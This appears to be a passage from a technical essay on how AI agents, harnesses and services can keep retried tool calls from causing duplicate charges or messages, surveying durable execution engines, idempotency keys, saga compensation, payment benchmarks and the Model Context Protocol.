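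An agent's task usually consists of many steps, and the agent may have to wait hours for a reply or an approval between them. Durable execution protects the sequence as a whole. The software that provides it, often called a workflow engine, keeps a log of completed steps outside the process doing the work. Suppose a program has the model draft a receipt, charges the customer $120 and emails the receipt:

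1. The engine runs the drafting step and saves the text in its log.
2. It runs the charging step, receives "charge 17, $120" and saves that result too.
3. It starts the email step, and the computer crashes.
4. Another computer starts the program from the beginning. For the first two steps, the engine returns the saved results without calling the model or the payment service.
5. The log holds no result for the email step, so the engine runs it.

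The second computer reaches the email step with the same receipt and charge number as the first, and the customer has paid once. But if the first computer sent the email just before it crashed, the customer gets two emails.

Durable execution can make a system much more reliable. Jarmak cites Netflix engineers who reported that temporary faults caused about 4% of their cloud-operations deployments to fail, and only 0.0001% after they moved coordination into a durable execution engine. Netflix's own team measured this, and the move changed several things at once. The figures also cover failed deployments, not duplicated ones.

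Adopting an engine added 11,662 lines, including 4,665 lines of tests, to a media system that Jarmak built. The workflow itself was only a small part of the change. Most of the effort went into things like stable identifiers, idempotent requests to outside services and tests with injected failures.

### The gap between an effect and its record

In step 2, the payment service commits the charge, and the engine saves the result a moment later. The ledger and the log belong to different companies, and no single operation can write to both. Jarmak calls the time between the two writes "the interval that cannot be closed". If the computer crashes during it, the log looks exactly as it would if the computer had crashed before charging. The engine has to follow the same rule in both cases:

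| When the engine saves its record, and what it does after a crash | Crash just before the charge | Crash just after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| After the charge; it runs any step without a record | 1 charge | 2 charges |
| Before the charge; it skips any step with a record | 0 charges | 1 charge |

If the engine saves the record before running a step instead of afterward, it risks skipping the step rather than repeating it. The engine can also save one record when a step starts and another when it finishes. Then only a step with a start record but no finish record is in doubt, but the engine still cannot tell whether that step charged the customer.

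Crashes rarely happen in this gap. Suppose a computer makes 1,000 charges a day, takes 50 milliseconds after each to save the result, and crashes once a day at a random moment. It spends 50 of the day's 86,400 seconds in the gap, so a crash would cause a duplicate about once in five years. A firm with 1,000 such computers would see a duplicate about every two days. Engines also re-run steps that take too long, which can happen far more often than crashes.

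### AWS's two settings

AWS's durable execution library logs a record that a step is starting, and programmers can choose whether it waits for confirmation that the record was saved before running the step. Under the default setting, "at-least-once per retry", it doesn't wait, and if something interrupts the step, the library runs it again on replay. Under "at-most-once per retry", it waits, and if it later finds that the step started but never finished, it raises an error instead of running the step again.

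The words "per retry" matter. AWS warns about the two settings that "neither guarantees the step runs exactly once across the entire workflow". If the programmer has also told the library to retry failed steps, the interruption counts as a failure, and the library makes another attempt. With one crash, no idempotency key and a second attempt that succeeds, the customer ends up with this many charges:

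| Setting | Retries after a failure | Crash just before the charge | Crash just after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-least-once | Either | 1 | 2 |
| At-most-once | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| At-most-once | No | 0, and an error | 1, and an error |

AWS uses the combination in the last row in its example of charging a card. In one warning, it says this will "guarantee the step runs exactly once end-to-end". That is wrong, because the computer may crash after the log confirms the starting record but before the charge. Elsewhere in the same manual, AWS more accurately describes the combination as limiting the step to a single attempt.

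The error is still useful because it identifies the step in doubt. The program can catch the error and list the customer's charges, or refer the matter to a person. By default, the library repeats the step without raising an error.

### What Temporal promises

Temporal, another widely known workflow engine, calls a step that can affect the outside world an "activity". According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, an activity with retries on will be "observed as completed exactly once", although it may run several times and may partly complete more than once. The guarantee applies to Temporal's own history of the workflow, which can show one completed charge while the payment service's ledger shows two.

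Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains that the engine detects a lost activity only when a time limit passes, and then retries it if the retry rules allow. A slow computer looks the same as a dead one, so the first attempt may still be charging the card when the second begins. If the limit is 30 seconds and the payment service takes 40, every attempt could time out before its charge goes through. Retries are unlimited by default, according to Temporal's *What is idempotency?*, so the customer could keep paying until somebody noticed.

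A programmer can prevent this by allowing only one attempt, so that Temporal does not repeat an activity that has timed out. The activity then executes at most once, but it may never make the charge.

Temporal's main recommendation is to make activities idempotent, if necessary with a key that the outside service honours. It suggests building the key from two identifiers, one for the workflow run and one for the activity. The combination stays the same across retries, as a key should, but it has two weaknesses:

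- A program may choose its own activity identifiers and use one again after the earlier activity has closed. If it calls every charge "charge", a second purchase in the same run gets the first one's key, and the payment service does not charge for it.
- If a user submits the whole task twice, the two runs have different identifiers. The payment service then sees two unrelated keys and charges the customer twice.

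As with LangGraph's steps, splitting a large activity into smaller ones limits what a retry repeats, at the cost of a longer history.

### Why the engine must save what the model wrote

Replay works only if the program calls the same steps in the same order as before. Ordinary programs can break this rule by reading the clock or choosing at random. Jarmak points out that every model call is also non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce a different output.

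Suppose the model returns a single $120 charge, and the computer crashes after the engine has saved the charge but not the model's output. On replay, the engine calls the model again, and this time the model returns two $60 charges, neither of which is in the log. The engine may detect the mismatch and stop. If it treats the two charges as new steps, the customer pays $240 in total. Keys made from a hash of each request would not help, because the contents have changed.

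The engine should therefore run each model call as a separate step and save the output before the program acts on it. Temporal allows activities to be non-deterministic, so a model call can run as an activity. If a crash destroys an answer before the engine saves it, the engine has to repeat the call and may get a different answer. This does no harm, because the program has not yet acted on the first answer.

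Saving the output also keeps the firm from paying for the same answer twice, but it does not correct errors in the answer. If the model mistakenly generated two charge requests, the engine will preserve both.

Updating the program can also break replay. If a workflow waits overnight for an approval and a programmer adds a step in the meantime, the new code may no longer match the old log. Jarmak therefore advises teams to mark versions explicitly, so that a run already under way can still follow its recorded history. Deleting old records is also risky, because a step without its record looks like one that never ran.

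### No duplicate, but no answer either

A system can prevent duplicates and still leave its owner not knowing what happened. Xu tested this by switching individual safeguards off in software that carries out an agent's actions. The full version did four main things:

- It refused actions that lacked valid authorisation.
- It saved a record before and after each action.
- It sent a key that the receiving service honoured.
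- After a crash, it asked that service what had happened, which Xu calls reconciliation.

It also sealed its records so that later tampering would show. The receiving service was a small database built for the experiment that could add an alert, create or update a ticket, and move a case to its next stage. A separate record counted what actually happened there.

Xu replayed the 96 recorded model responses in 7,513 trials on a Windows computer and 7,513 on a Linux computer. Each trial ran on a single machine, so the study did not test what happens when one computer takes over work from another.

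The full version caused no repeats, while each simpler version caused them in 117 of 200 trials. A version without the before-and-after records also caused no repeats, which suggests that the key was mainly responsible for preventing them. But that version left all 170 effects without a final entry in the agent's own records, so anyone relying on those records would not have known that the actions were complete.

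The number of repeats overstates the harm. In the 100 trials with lost or delayed replies, each simpler version repeated 66 actions. Of these repeats, 32 added an extra alert and 34 updated a ticket a second time, which may have changed nothing. The other 34 actions moved a case to its next stage, and none took effect twice because the service accepted the move only if the case was still at the previous stage.

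Reconciliation, in which the software checks the service for evidence of an action's effect, mattered after crashes as well as after lost replies. The software caused no duplicates after crashes without it, but left all 100 outcomes unknown until reconciliation was added, which resolved them all. The service could confirm that the effect existed, confirm that it did not, or be unable to determine either, in which case the action stayed open.

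This result depends partly on how the software handled unfinished actions. When it received a repeat request for one, it reported the action as ambiguous and did not forward the request, so the service could not return its stored reply. In Li's Proposition 2, the agent instead resends the request with the same key until it gets an answer. If the service stores its replies reliably, this prevents a duplicate and tells the agent the outcome. Xu's title, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, is therefore right about a system that only suppresses repeats, but a key can support recovery if the software resends the request with it.

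The full version was much slower when nothing went wrong:

| Computer | Simplest version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 20.57 actions per second | 3.00 |
| Linux | 318.81 actions per second | 41.94 |

It therefore ran at about one-seventh of the simplest version's speed. Refusing unauthorised actions caused almost no slowdown, while saving authorisations and an ordinary log roughly halved the speed. Xu did not time the remaining safeguards separately, so the full slowdown can't be attributed to preventing duplicates alone. The Windows computer also wrote its output to an external USB drive. Even there, the median action took only about 91 milliseconds longer, a negligible delay for a single agent if its model needs several seconds to write each call. The lower capacity would matter more for a service that runs thousands of agents at once.

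Requiring complete records also caused some failures. When Xu made the software fail to write or save its evidence, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it would not mark an action as finished without that evidence.

The trials support the general pattern better than the exact percentages. The trials on each computer reused 24 invented cases, so they are far from 7,513 independent tests. Xu also built both the software and the service it contacted. A real payment service might respond to a reconciliation request with an outdated list of charges, or not support such requests.

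## What can an agent do when a service accepts no key?

A payment service that accepts no idempotency key treats every request to charge $120 as a new one. The agent can still prevent a duplicate if something else in the request identifies a repeat. Otherwise, it can delay the charge until it is sure the charge is needed, undo a duplicate afterwards, or stop and ask a person.

### Making a repeat recognisable

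Suppose a customer owes $200, and the agent has to add $120 for invoice 1042. It can phrase the request in several ways:

| Method | Request | Still works if the first request commits late? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional write | Set the bill to $320 if it is still at version 7 | Yes |
| Uniqueness rule | Add a charge for invoice 1042, in a table that allows one charge per invoice | Yes |
| Update-or-insert | Set the charge for invoice 1042 to $120, and create it if it is missing | Yes |
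| Searchable reference | Charge $120 with the description "INV-1042" | No |

A conditional write changes a record only if the record's version number, which goes up with every change, matches the one in the request. Suppose an agent reads version 7 of a bill and sends a change conditional on that version. If the change goes through but the reply gets lost, the bill is now at version 8, so the service refuses the same request when the agent resends it. If the first request is only late, the retry changes the bill, and the service refuses the original when it arrives.

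The agent can't tell from the refusal who changed the record. A clerk may have added a different item, so the agent has to read the bill and look for the $120 charge. A careless agent might treat the refusal as an ordinary conflict, read the new total and send "set the bill to $440 if it is still at version 8", which would add the charge a second time. Conditional writes also need an existing record, so they don't work for sending an email, which has no version until it is sent.

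When an action adds a new record, a uniqueness rule in the database stops a retry from adding it twice. If the rule allows only one payment per invoice number, that number serves as the key, as a migration's name does in a history table. The rule also blocks legitimate repeats, such as a second instalment on the same invoice. It prevents only duplicate rows, so if the code emails the receipt before adding the row, a retry sends a second email before the database rejects the row.

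If an agent uses an upsert (update-or-insert), a repeated write succeeds and changes nothing, so the model gets no error to misread. In Li's tests, frontier models created no duplicates with idempotent writes. As with other idempotent writes, a delayed copy of the write can still overwrite a newer value.

When a message about a payment is repeated, some records can show one payment while others show two. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant whose systems receive delayed, lost and repeated payment messages. The payment processor keeps one status per payment, so a second "settled" message has no effect there. The ledger adds a line for every message, and the bank feed can also list the same money twice. An agent that sees two lines in the ledger should therefore check the processor's record before it refunds anything, because it might otherwise return the only payment.

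A searchable reference helps the agent tell this $120 charge from last month's and makes a duplicate easier to find and refund, but it does not stop the service from charging twice. The harness should choose the reference before the first attempt and use the same one for every retry. Search in Li's simulated services returns only records that contain every search term, so an agent that rewords an email's subject between attempts could miss the earlier email.

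If the service has no field for a reference, the agent can compare values before and after the request, a method Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues describe in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (2025). Suppose the agent tries to add a $120 charge to a $200 bill. If the bill then shows $320, the charge went through. If it still shows $200, the agent sends the request again, and if it shows any other amount, the agent cannot tell whether the charge went through. The method assumes that the agent can lock the bill in the meantime. Without a lock, somebody else's $120 charge would look like the agent's own. A bill that still shows $200 may also change later if the first request is in flight. Stonebraker and colleagues call the procedure "a mess" and note that most platforms just assume idempotency.

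### Holding the effect back

Some services split an action into a harmless part and a final one. For example, an agent can save a receipt as a draft and send it in a second call. If saving the draft times out, the agent can save it again and delete any extra copy without the customer seeing it. Card payments are often split into an authorisation, which reserves the money, and a capture, which collects it. A duplicate authorisation ties up another $120 of the customer's credit but does not charge them.

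The final call to send an email draft can still time out. Retrying it is safe if the email service sends each draft only once, because the draft's identifier then works like a key. Otherwise, the retry may send a duplicate email.

A firm can also add a delay itself, for example by holding outgoing emails in a queue for five minutes. A program can then check the queue for duplicates, such as two receipts for invoice 1042, and delete one. It will miss a duplicate that enters the queue after the first receipt has been sent.

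Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, apply this idea to a group of tool calls that belong together:

1. Atomix runs reversible actions, such as refundable bookings, immediately and records how to undo them.
2. It holds back irreversible actions, such as emails, and tells the agent that they are queued.
3. When the agent has made all its calls, Atomix closes the group to further actions.
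4. It waits for earlier work on the same records to finish and checks that nothing the agent read has changed.
5. It then releases the queued actions. If something has failed, it discards them and undoes the others in reverse order.

If a step that emails a receipt fails and starts again, Atomix discards the first receipt before it has left. To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues aborted tasks in five different ways and counted the emails that went out anyway:

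| Approach | Unwanted emails in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Separate "try", "confirm" and "cancel" calls for each tool | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Undoing actions afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every approach delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Atomix was no safer than the separate calls, but it needed about 17 lines of code per tool instead of 50. The test mainly measured unwanted emails, and only the 200 from checkpoints came from software repeating a call.

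The evidence on duplicates is weaker. Mohammadi and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated retail tasks and made 10% of calls fail. When calls took effect but returned an error, Atomix completed 63% of tasks cleanly, against 30% without protection. When the simulator silently delivered requests twice, Atomix completed 67% cleanly, against 73% without protection, so it showed no benefit. With 30% of calls failing in various ways, Atomix reached 57% and restoring a checkpoint reached 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. The other approaches reached at most 7%.

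Atomix controls when an email is sent, but the reply to the call that sends it can still get lost. Atomix's record of past calls prevents some repeats, but Mohammadi and colleagues exclude cases where the outside service acts before Atomix has recorded the call. If a group contains two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and software that sits above the tools cannot prevent this.

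Ordering steps carefully helps even without such software. Stonebraker and colleagues advise putting an irreversible step, such as a machine paying out cash, last so that no later failure can require undoing it. A task with two irreversible steps has to become two workflows, each ending with one of them.

### Undoing a duplicate

If a duplicate has already happened, the agent can try to offset it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, introduced a general method for long database jobs. They split a job into smaller transactions, and the system guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions amend the part that did. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted this to language models. Write T₁, T₂, … for the steps and C₁, C₂, … for the actions that compensate for them. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

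Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁.

Suppose T₁ charges the customer, T₂ reserves an item and T₃ books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the system releases the item and then refunds the charge. It doesn't cancel the courier, because it treats a failed step as having changed nothing. That is correct for a rolled-back database transaction, but a tool call that times out may have worked. The courier could then arrive to collect a cancelled order. Before compensating, the agent has to find out what the last step did, or use a cancellation that does no harm if there is no booking.

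Compensation also differs from restoring the old value. If the agent adds $120 to a $200 bill by mistake and a clerk then adds $30, setting the bill back to $200 would erase the clerk's charge. The agent should subtract $120 instead. Percentage changes are harder to reverse. If an agent wrongly raises a $110 price by 10% to $121 and a clerk then adds $5, dividing $126 by 1.1 gives $114.55 instead of the correct $115, because the division also reduces the clerk's $5.

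A compensating action cannot recall an email that the customer has read, and an apology adds another message. Refunds and cancellations may cost money. WSO2's *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?* gives the example of a flight cancellation fee, and recommends human approval for actions that are irreversible and serious.

An agent can also undo a duplicate twice. Suppose it has charged the customer twice and asks the payment service to refund $120, but the reply gets lost. If it asks again, the customer may get $240 back, leaving the firm unpaid. A request to "refund charge 18" is safer, because the service can refuse to refund the same charge again. In Li's billing service, refunds are idempotent. The harness and the model may also each issue a refund if neither has a record of the other's.

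### What the saga systems measured

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems, such as getting guests to a wedding on time. In one, a traffic alert arrives at 1:00 p.m., after a guest called Pat has driven to the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 made a new plan that had Pat set out for the airport again. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions, which is meant to prevent such repeats. Chang and Geng compare individual plans and don't report how often any system duplicated an action.

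*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it or looks for an alternative, and if neither works, it undoes the earlier calls. It then tells the model what it has undone, which should make a second refund less likely. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, after repairing SagaLLM's published code, which had failed to run.

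The comparison used three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. In one, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. RAC handled 8 of 9 runs correctly, SagaLLM handled 4, and an ordinary agent with instructions on how to recover handled 3. When GPT-5.4, a stronger model, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC handled only 6 of 9 and failed every run of the flight problem.

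In another run with no limits on time or cost, SagaLLM replanned ten times and performed 34,000 unnecessary compensations. On live services, each could have been a cancellation with a fee.

RAC has three weaknesses that matter for duplicates. If it classifies a timeout as temporary, it retries the call, which can charge the customer again. If it finds no way to undo an action, it treats the action as having no side effects, which is reasonable for printing text on a screen but not for sending an email. RAC also depends on detecting a failure, but after a redelivery every call appears to have succeeded, so nothing would trigger an undo.

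### When waiting is the best first move

An agent can also choose not to repeat the action and report its outcome as uncertain. In 84 of Li's late-commit runs, the agent never sent the write again, and about 99% of them ended with exactly one effect. Asking the all-knowing simulated operator made this easier.

FinalityBench tests such restraint in payments. The agent receives an order whose capture is still pending and has to decide whether to ship the goods, submit the capture again, refund the customer, ask an analyst or wait. It can also query the true status of the payment, but the answer is "unknown" until the payment has settled or failed. One case runs as follows:

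| Time | Event | Answer to the status query |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | The merchant submits the capture | Unknown |
| 120 s | The agent receives the case | Unknown |
| 300 s | The payment settles, but the message to the processor's status page gets lost | Settled |
| 360 s | The payment appears in the bank feed | Settled |
| 600 s | The deadline for shipping passes | Settled |

If the agent trusts the status page and submits the capture again under a new key, the customer pays twice. The service accepts keys, but a new key gives no more protection than no key. An agent that waits and repeats the query learns the answer after three minutes and can still ship on time.

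Sharma also built 45 pairs of cases that look identical when the agent receives them. In one case of each pair the payment later settles, and in the other it fails. The agent cannot tell them apart by reasoning at that moment, and waiting may be the best first move in both.

Sharma compared simple programs over 321 cases, running each case with five different patterns of message faults. The best program, which took no irreversible action until the status query gave a final answer, made exactly the right decision in 85% of runs. A program that shipped at the first sign of payment came second, at 66%, because most payments settle. But on the pairs it lost the most, an average of $254 per case, compared with $104 for the program that waited.

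On a smaller set of 86 runs, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and the waiting program were both exactly right in 93%, but the model's mistakes cost more, an average of $14 per run against $6. The three models that completed the test used the status query in nearly every run. Their instructions included the strong hint that a submitted capture has no outcome until the processor produces one.

The benchmark provides more evidence about shipping too early than about duplicate charges. Only a program that acted at random ever charged a customer twice, because the others reused the original key or did not resubmit. The program that waited for a final answer lost $245 per case when the outcome came after the shipping deadline. The dollar amounts depend on prices and fees that Sharma chose, but under 45 different sets of costs, the waiting program still did better than every program that did not wait for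 a final answer.

### A rule for choosing

The earlier comparison between retrying and giving up can include asking a person. As before, a duplicate costs *D* and a missing action costs *M*. If *p* is the probability that the first attempt has taken effect or still will, retrying has an expected cost of *pD* and skipping one of (1 − *p*)*M*. Asking costs *H*, including the delay, provided that the person always knows the answer. The agent should choose the cheapest option. As an illustration with invented numbers, take *D* = $200, *M* = $50 and *H* = $15:

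| *p* | Retry | Skip | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $47.50 | $15 | Retry |
| 20% | $40 | $40 | $15 | Ask |
| 60% | $120 | $20 | $15 | Ask |
| 90% | $180 | $5 | $15 | Skip |

Retrying is cheapest if *p* is below *H*/*D*, here 7.5%, and skipping is cheapest if *p* is above 1 − *H*/*M*, here 70%. In between, the agent should ask. Asking is never worthwhile if it costs more than *MD*/(*M* + *D*), here $40, because retrying or skipping is then cheaper at every *p*.

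The person may not know the answer either. Suppose they can answer with probability *r*, and the agent skips the action when they can't. At *p* = 60%, asking then costs $15 + (1 − *r*) × $20, which is less than the $20 for skipping only if *r* is above 75%. If the firm can easily refund a duplicate, *D* falls to the cost of the refund and the annoyance, and retrying becomes more attractive.

A read-back changes *p*. Suppose that, of all timeouts, 50% hide an effect that is already visible, 10% hide one that is still to come and 40% hide nothing. Before looking, *p* is 60%. If an up-to-date list shows no charge, only the last two groups remain, and

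p = 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%.

If the agent waits until half of the late requests would have arrived and still finds nothing, *p* falls to 5/45, or 11%. With the costs above, it should still ask.

*p* is hard to know, because neither a timeout message nor a benchmark reveals it. A firm could check its own timed-out requests a day later and count how many had taken effect, but it might need many of them. If none of 20 had taken effect, the true share could still be as high as 14%, which is too high for retrying in this example. The firm would need 39 in a row that had not taken effect to bring the upper limit below 7.5%. The estimate could still be wrong during an outage, when the service may fail differently than usual.

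## Should the model, the harness or the service prevent duplicates?

The model has the customer's instructions, the harness can keep a record of the requests it sent, and only the service can record which ones arrived. Each can therefore stop some duplicates that the others would miss.

### The case for better models

A careful model can avoid many duplicates even at services that will never add their own protection. An agent that books tables through restaurants' web forms can't count on every restaurant accepting idempotency keys, but it can check for an existing booking before submitting the form again. The model can also tell from the conversation whether a customer wants two identical gift cards. If a model reruns a script only to read its output, the harness can't distinguish the rerun from an ordinary new command, so the model is best placed to avoid the mistake.

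Models also seem to be improving. In LIMBO, the duplicate rate after late commits was 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Some of the more careful runs relied on the simulated operator, but when Li stopped the operator from answering, the agents' duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when it could answer. The lack of a reply did not make the agents retry more, though some actions may have stayed undone.

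But Li concludes that reasoning cannot ensure that a write without a key happens exactly once after a late commit or a redelivery.

### The case for the harness

A harness can store a key and the original request outside the model's context, so they survive when the context is summarized, the agent restarts or another model takes over. Gopnal Swamy assigns responsibility for exactly-once behaviour to the harness. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, by Mansoor and colleagues, describes a wrapper that puts both the keys and the checking in this layer.

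The harness can also keep a key stable more reliably than the model can, because a model may change the request when it retries, as tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out. AWS advises harness builders to pass a job's key, or one derived from it, to any agent that takes over part of the job. If the currency-exchange agent had done this, the wallet agent could have recognised the second order as a repeat of the first.

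This protection can be simple. Li's guard has fewer than 200 lines of code and ran with four harnesses without changes to any of them. But Agent Blueprint's *Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents* reports that in early 2026 the official manuals of six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, described no built-in key management for tool calls. This is one blog's reading of the manuals, and the frameworks may have changed since.

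A harness still depends on the service to honour its keys. Li predicted before the experiments that the guard would cut duplicates to 2% or less in every production harness, but with LIMBO's standard services, most of which accept no keys, the duplicate rate remained 28% to 29%. Xu's software prevented every repeat in its tests, but it combined stable identifiers with a service that checked them, and Xu notes the experiment can't separate their effects.

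### The case for the service

Only the service receives both a delayed original request and its retry. If a payment company adds idempotency keys, it can protect every customer whose software uses them, whatever the model or harness. Li found that the most effective remedy was "not a better model but a contract that makes repetition harmless".

But a service can't recognise a repeat that arrives with a new key. If a model charges a customer again to check that charging works, and the harness treats this as a new action, the service will accept the charge. The best place to prevent a duplicate therefore depends on its cause:

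| Cause of the duplicate | Model | Harness | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after a lost reply | Can check first | Can check first or reuse a key | Can recognise the key |
| Retry while the first request is late | Can hold back or ask | Can hold back or reuse a key | Can recognise the key |
| Automatic retry by a client library | Cannot see it | Can turn it off or attach a key | Can recognise the key |
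| Redelivery | Cannot see it | Can attach a key in advance | Can recognise the key |
| Repeating a successful action to check it | Can read a record instead | Can block it if it has a list of intended actions | Can block it only if the key is the same |

### What LIMBO's shares mean

Li tried to measure how much each part matters. The analysis covers 3,312 runs with eight models in which a duplicate was possible. It uses the model, the type of fault and the tool contract to predict which runs contain a duplicate, and scores the prediction with a measure called McFadden's pseudo-R²:

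R² = 1 − ln L₁ / ln L₀

*L*₁ is the probability that the prediction gives to the results that occurred. *L*₀ is the probability of those results if every run has the same chance of a duplicate. The score is 0 if the three factors don't improve the prediction and approaches 1 if they predict the results almost perfectly.

Li divides the score among the factors using Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every possible order of adding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contract alone scores 0.30, the model alone 0.20 and both together 0.60. The contract adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, or 0.35 on average. The model adds 0.25 on average. Their shares of the explained variance are then 58% and 42%.

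| | Faults that a read-back resolves | Faults that it cannot resolve | All of these faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model | 53% | 8% | 9% |
| Share of the tool contract | 30% | 81% | 36% |
| Share of the type of fault | 18% | 10% | 56% |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Runs with a duplicate | 11% | 66% | 38% |

For these faults, differences between the tested models account for about half (53%) of what the three factors can predict. A better model would not necessarily prevent 53% of duplicates.

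The shares also depend on what Li chose to vary. In a second experiment with only frontier models, the model's share for resolvable faults fell to 39%, because these models behave more alike. If every write in a benchmark had the same contract, the contract's share would be zero, even if adding keys would prevent most duplicates. A firm therefore can't use the shares to decide where to spend its money.

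Li planned the analysis in the last column in advance, while the split by kind of fault came later. The split is reasonable because it follows from the proof that read-backs can't resolve late commits, but a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the model hardly matters.

In the standard setup, the contract also varies with the task. For instance, only charges and Mastodon posts accept keys, so some of the contract's apparent effect could come from other differences between those writes and the rest. There are only 12 kinds of task, and the estimates depend on the statistical method. Non-idempotent writes with a lagging or missing read-back had 6.4 times the odds of a duplicate compared with other writes by one method, and 2.9 times the odds (95% interval 1.4 to 6.0) by a more cautious one.

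The better evidence is that duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every write accepted a key. The tasks stayed the same, so differences between them can't explain the drop.

### Why the choice of harness hardly mattered

Li ran the same faults in the minimal harness and in three products: GitHub's Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Duplicate rates ranged from 26% to 30%. The harness accounted for 3% of the explained variance where a read-back resolves the fault and 0% where it doesn't, although Li had predicted at least 10% overall. The harnesses differed much more in their use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A run used about 153,000 tokens in Codex CLI and 12,000 in the minimal harness.

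Harnesses may still matter despite this result, because the four tested were probably alike in the features most relevant to duplicates. Li gave them all the same instructions, limited them to LIMBO's tools where possible and started each run in an empty directory. None of them seems to have resent timed-out writes on its own, since duplicates after a lost acknowledgement were rare with the stronger models. A harness that did resend them would probably have done much worse, as Li's test of automatic retries suggests.

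The tasks were also short to medium in length, so they hardly tested whether a harness keeps a record of a charge after it has summarised a long conversation. Keeping that record is one of the main reasons for having the harness prevent duplicates.

### How far software on the client's side can go

Li's software reached 87% exactly-once success when it could see pending requests, which is an upper limit for protection without new idempotency keys. It still produced a duplicate in 105 runs, and in 95% of those the duplicate was a redelivered write that had no key. When keys were accepted everywhere and the guard attached them, success reached 99%.

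Both figures depend on the mix of faults. Let *r* be the share of faulted runs with a redelivery. Since 74% of redeliveries led to a duplicate and the all-knowing client prevented nearly all others, its success rate is roughly

1 − 0.74r.

The reported 87% implies that about one in six faulted runs was a redelivery. Without any new keys, the same client would reach about 99% if redeliveries made up only 1% of a firm's faults, but 63% if they made up half. The result also depends on the services, because a firm whose agents only charge cards through a service that accepts keys would need little else.

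The 99% is also an average. In runs with late commits, keys and the guard together achieved 93%, while the all-knowing client achieved 100%. Keys are still more practical, because a real client can't see requests in flight.

### What the Model Context Protocol provides

Most of these remedies require the harness and the service to agree on how to mark a repeated request. The Model Context Protocol's `idempotentHint` label describes a tool as idempotent but doesn't identify repeated requests. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), clients must not trust such labels unless they trust the server.

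When the protocol's developers first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use information that it can't trust. As a compromise, the developers called every label a hint. According to Model Context Protocol, guarantees should come from elsewhere, such as the software that runs the tools.

A server can also get the label wrong by accident. In slides for a developer conference, Munjal describes a tool called "ensure_user" that sounded safe to repeat but replaced the user's access key on every call. Three retries locked out three connected programs.

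A correct label warns the client that retrying a charge could create a second one, but it doesn't make the retry safe. In March 2026, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026) proposed a change to the protocol's Python software that would have added a standard field for idempotency keys and let clients retry timed-out calls with the same key. A maintainer closed it the same day because the software can't add fields that the specification lacks. The protocol's developers had already left keys for a later proposal, which nobody had yet filed.

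The version of July 2026 has no such field either, and some of its rules affect retries:

- **Lost replies.** If the connection carrying a reply breaks, the reply is gone. The list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) tells clients to send the request again under a new request ID, so a server can't use that ID to recognise the repeat. The previous version had a way to resume a broken reply.
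- **Cancelled calls.** Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server must treat a closed reply stream as a cancellation and send nothing further about the request. But it only "should" stop the work, so a charge can still go through after the client has hung up.
- **Questions to the user.** If a tool needs more information, the client collects it and sends the original call again with the answers. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* notes that this resumption is a retry. A tool that charges the customer before asking its question could charge again afterwards, as LangGraph's restarted steps can.
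- **Errors.** One flag covers both invalid input and a failure at the outside service, and the specification describes such errors as feedback for retrying "with adjusted parameters". After a timeout, that advice could lead a model to repeat a charge that went through.

An optional extension for long-running tasks comes closest to a status lookup. The server returns an identifier, which the client uses to check the task's status. If the reply containing the identifier is lost, the client can't find the task by listing all tasks, because the new version removed that function.

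TinyFish also quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and is left to the message format and the message queue. The message format doesn't help much, because a repeated request gets a new ID.

A server can add a key to its own tools as an ordinary argument. LIMBO's tools do this, and agents used the keys. But if one tool calls the argument "idempotency_key" and another "request_ref", a harness can't attach keys without instructions for each tool. Li therefore proposes that the protocol add a standard key argument, a read-back operation for every write, and documented limits on how late a request can take effect and how long the effect can stay hidden. None of these appears in the July list of changes.

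### Web standards and payment protocols

The draft by Jena and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards, would give keys a common header name in ordinary web requests. A harness could then send keys the same way to every service that supports them. A tool server between the agent and the payment service would also have to pass the key on.

The clearest requirement for payments is still that each authorisation should have at most one economic effect, as set out in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*. The draft protocol that broke this rule shows that checking authorisations is not enough if the service mishandles a repeated request.

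### Who pays for a duplicate purchase?

The law on this seems unsettled. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, considers an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to search. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

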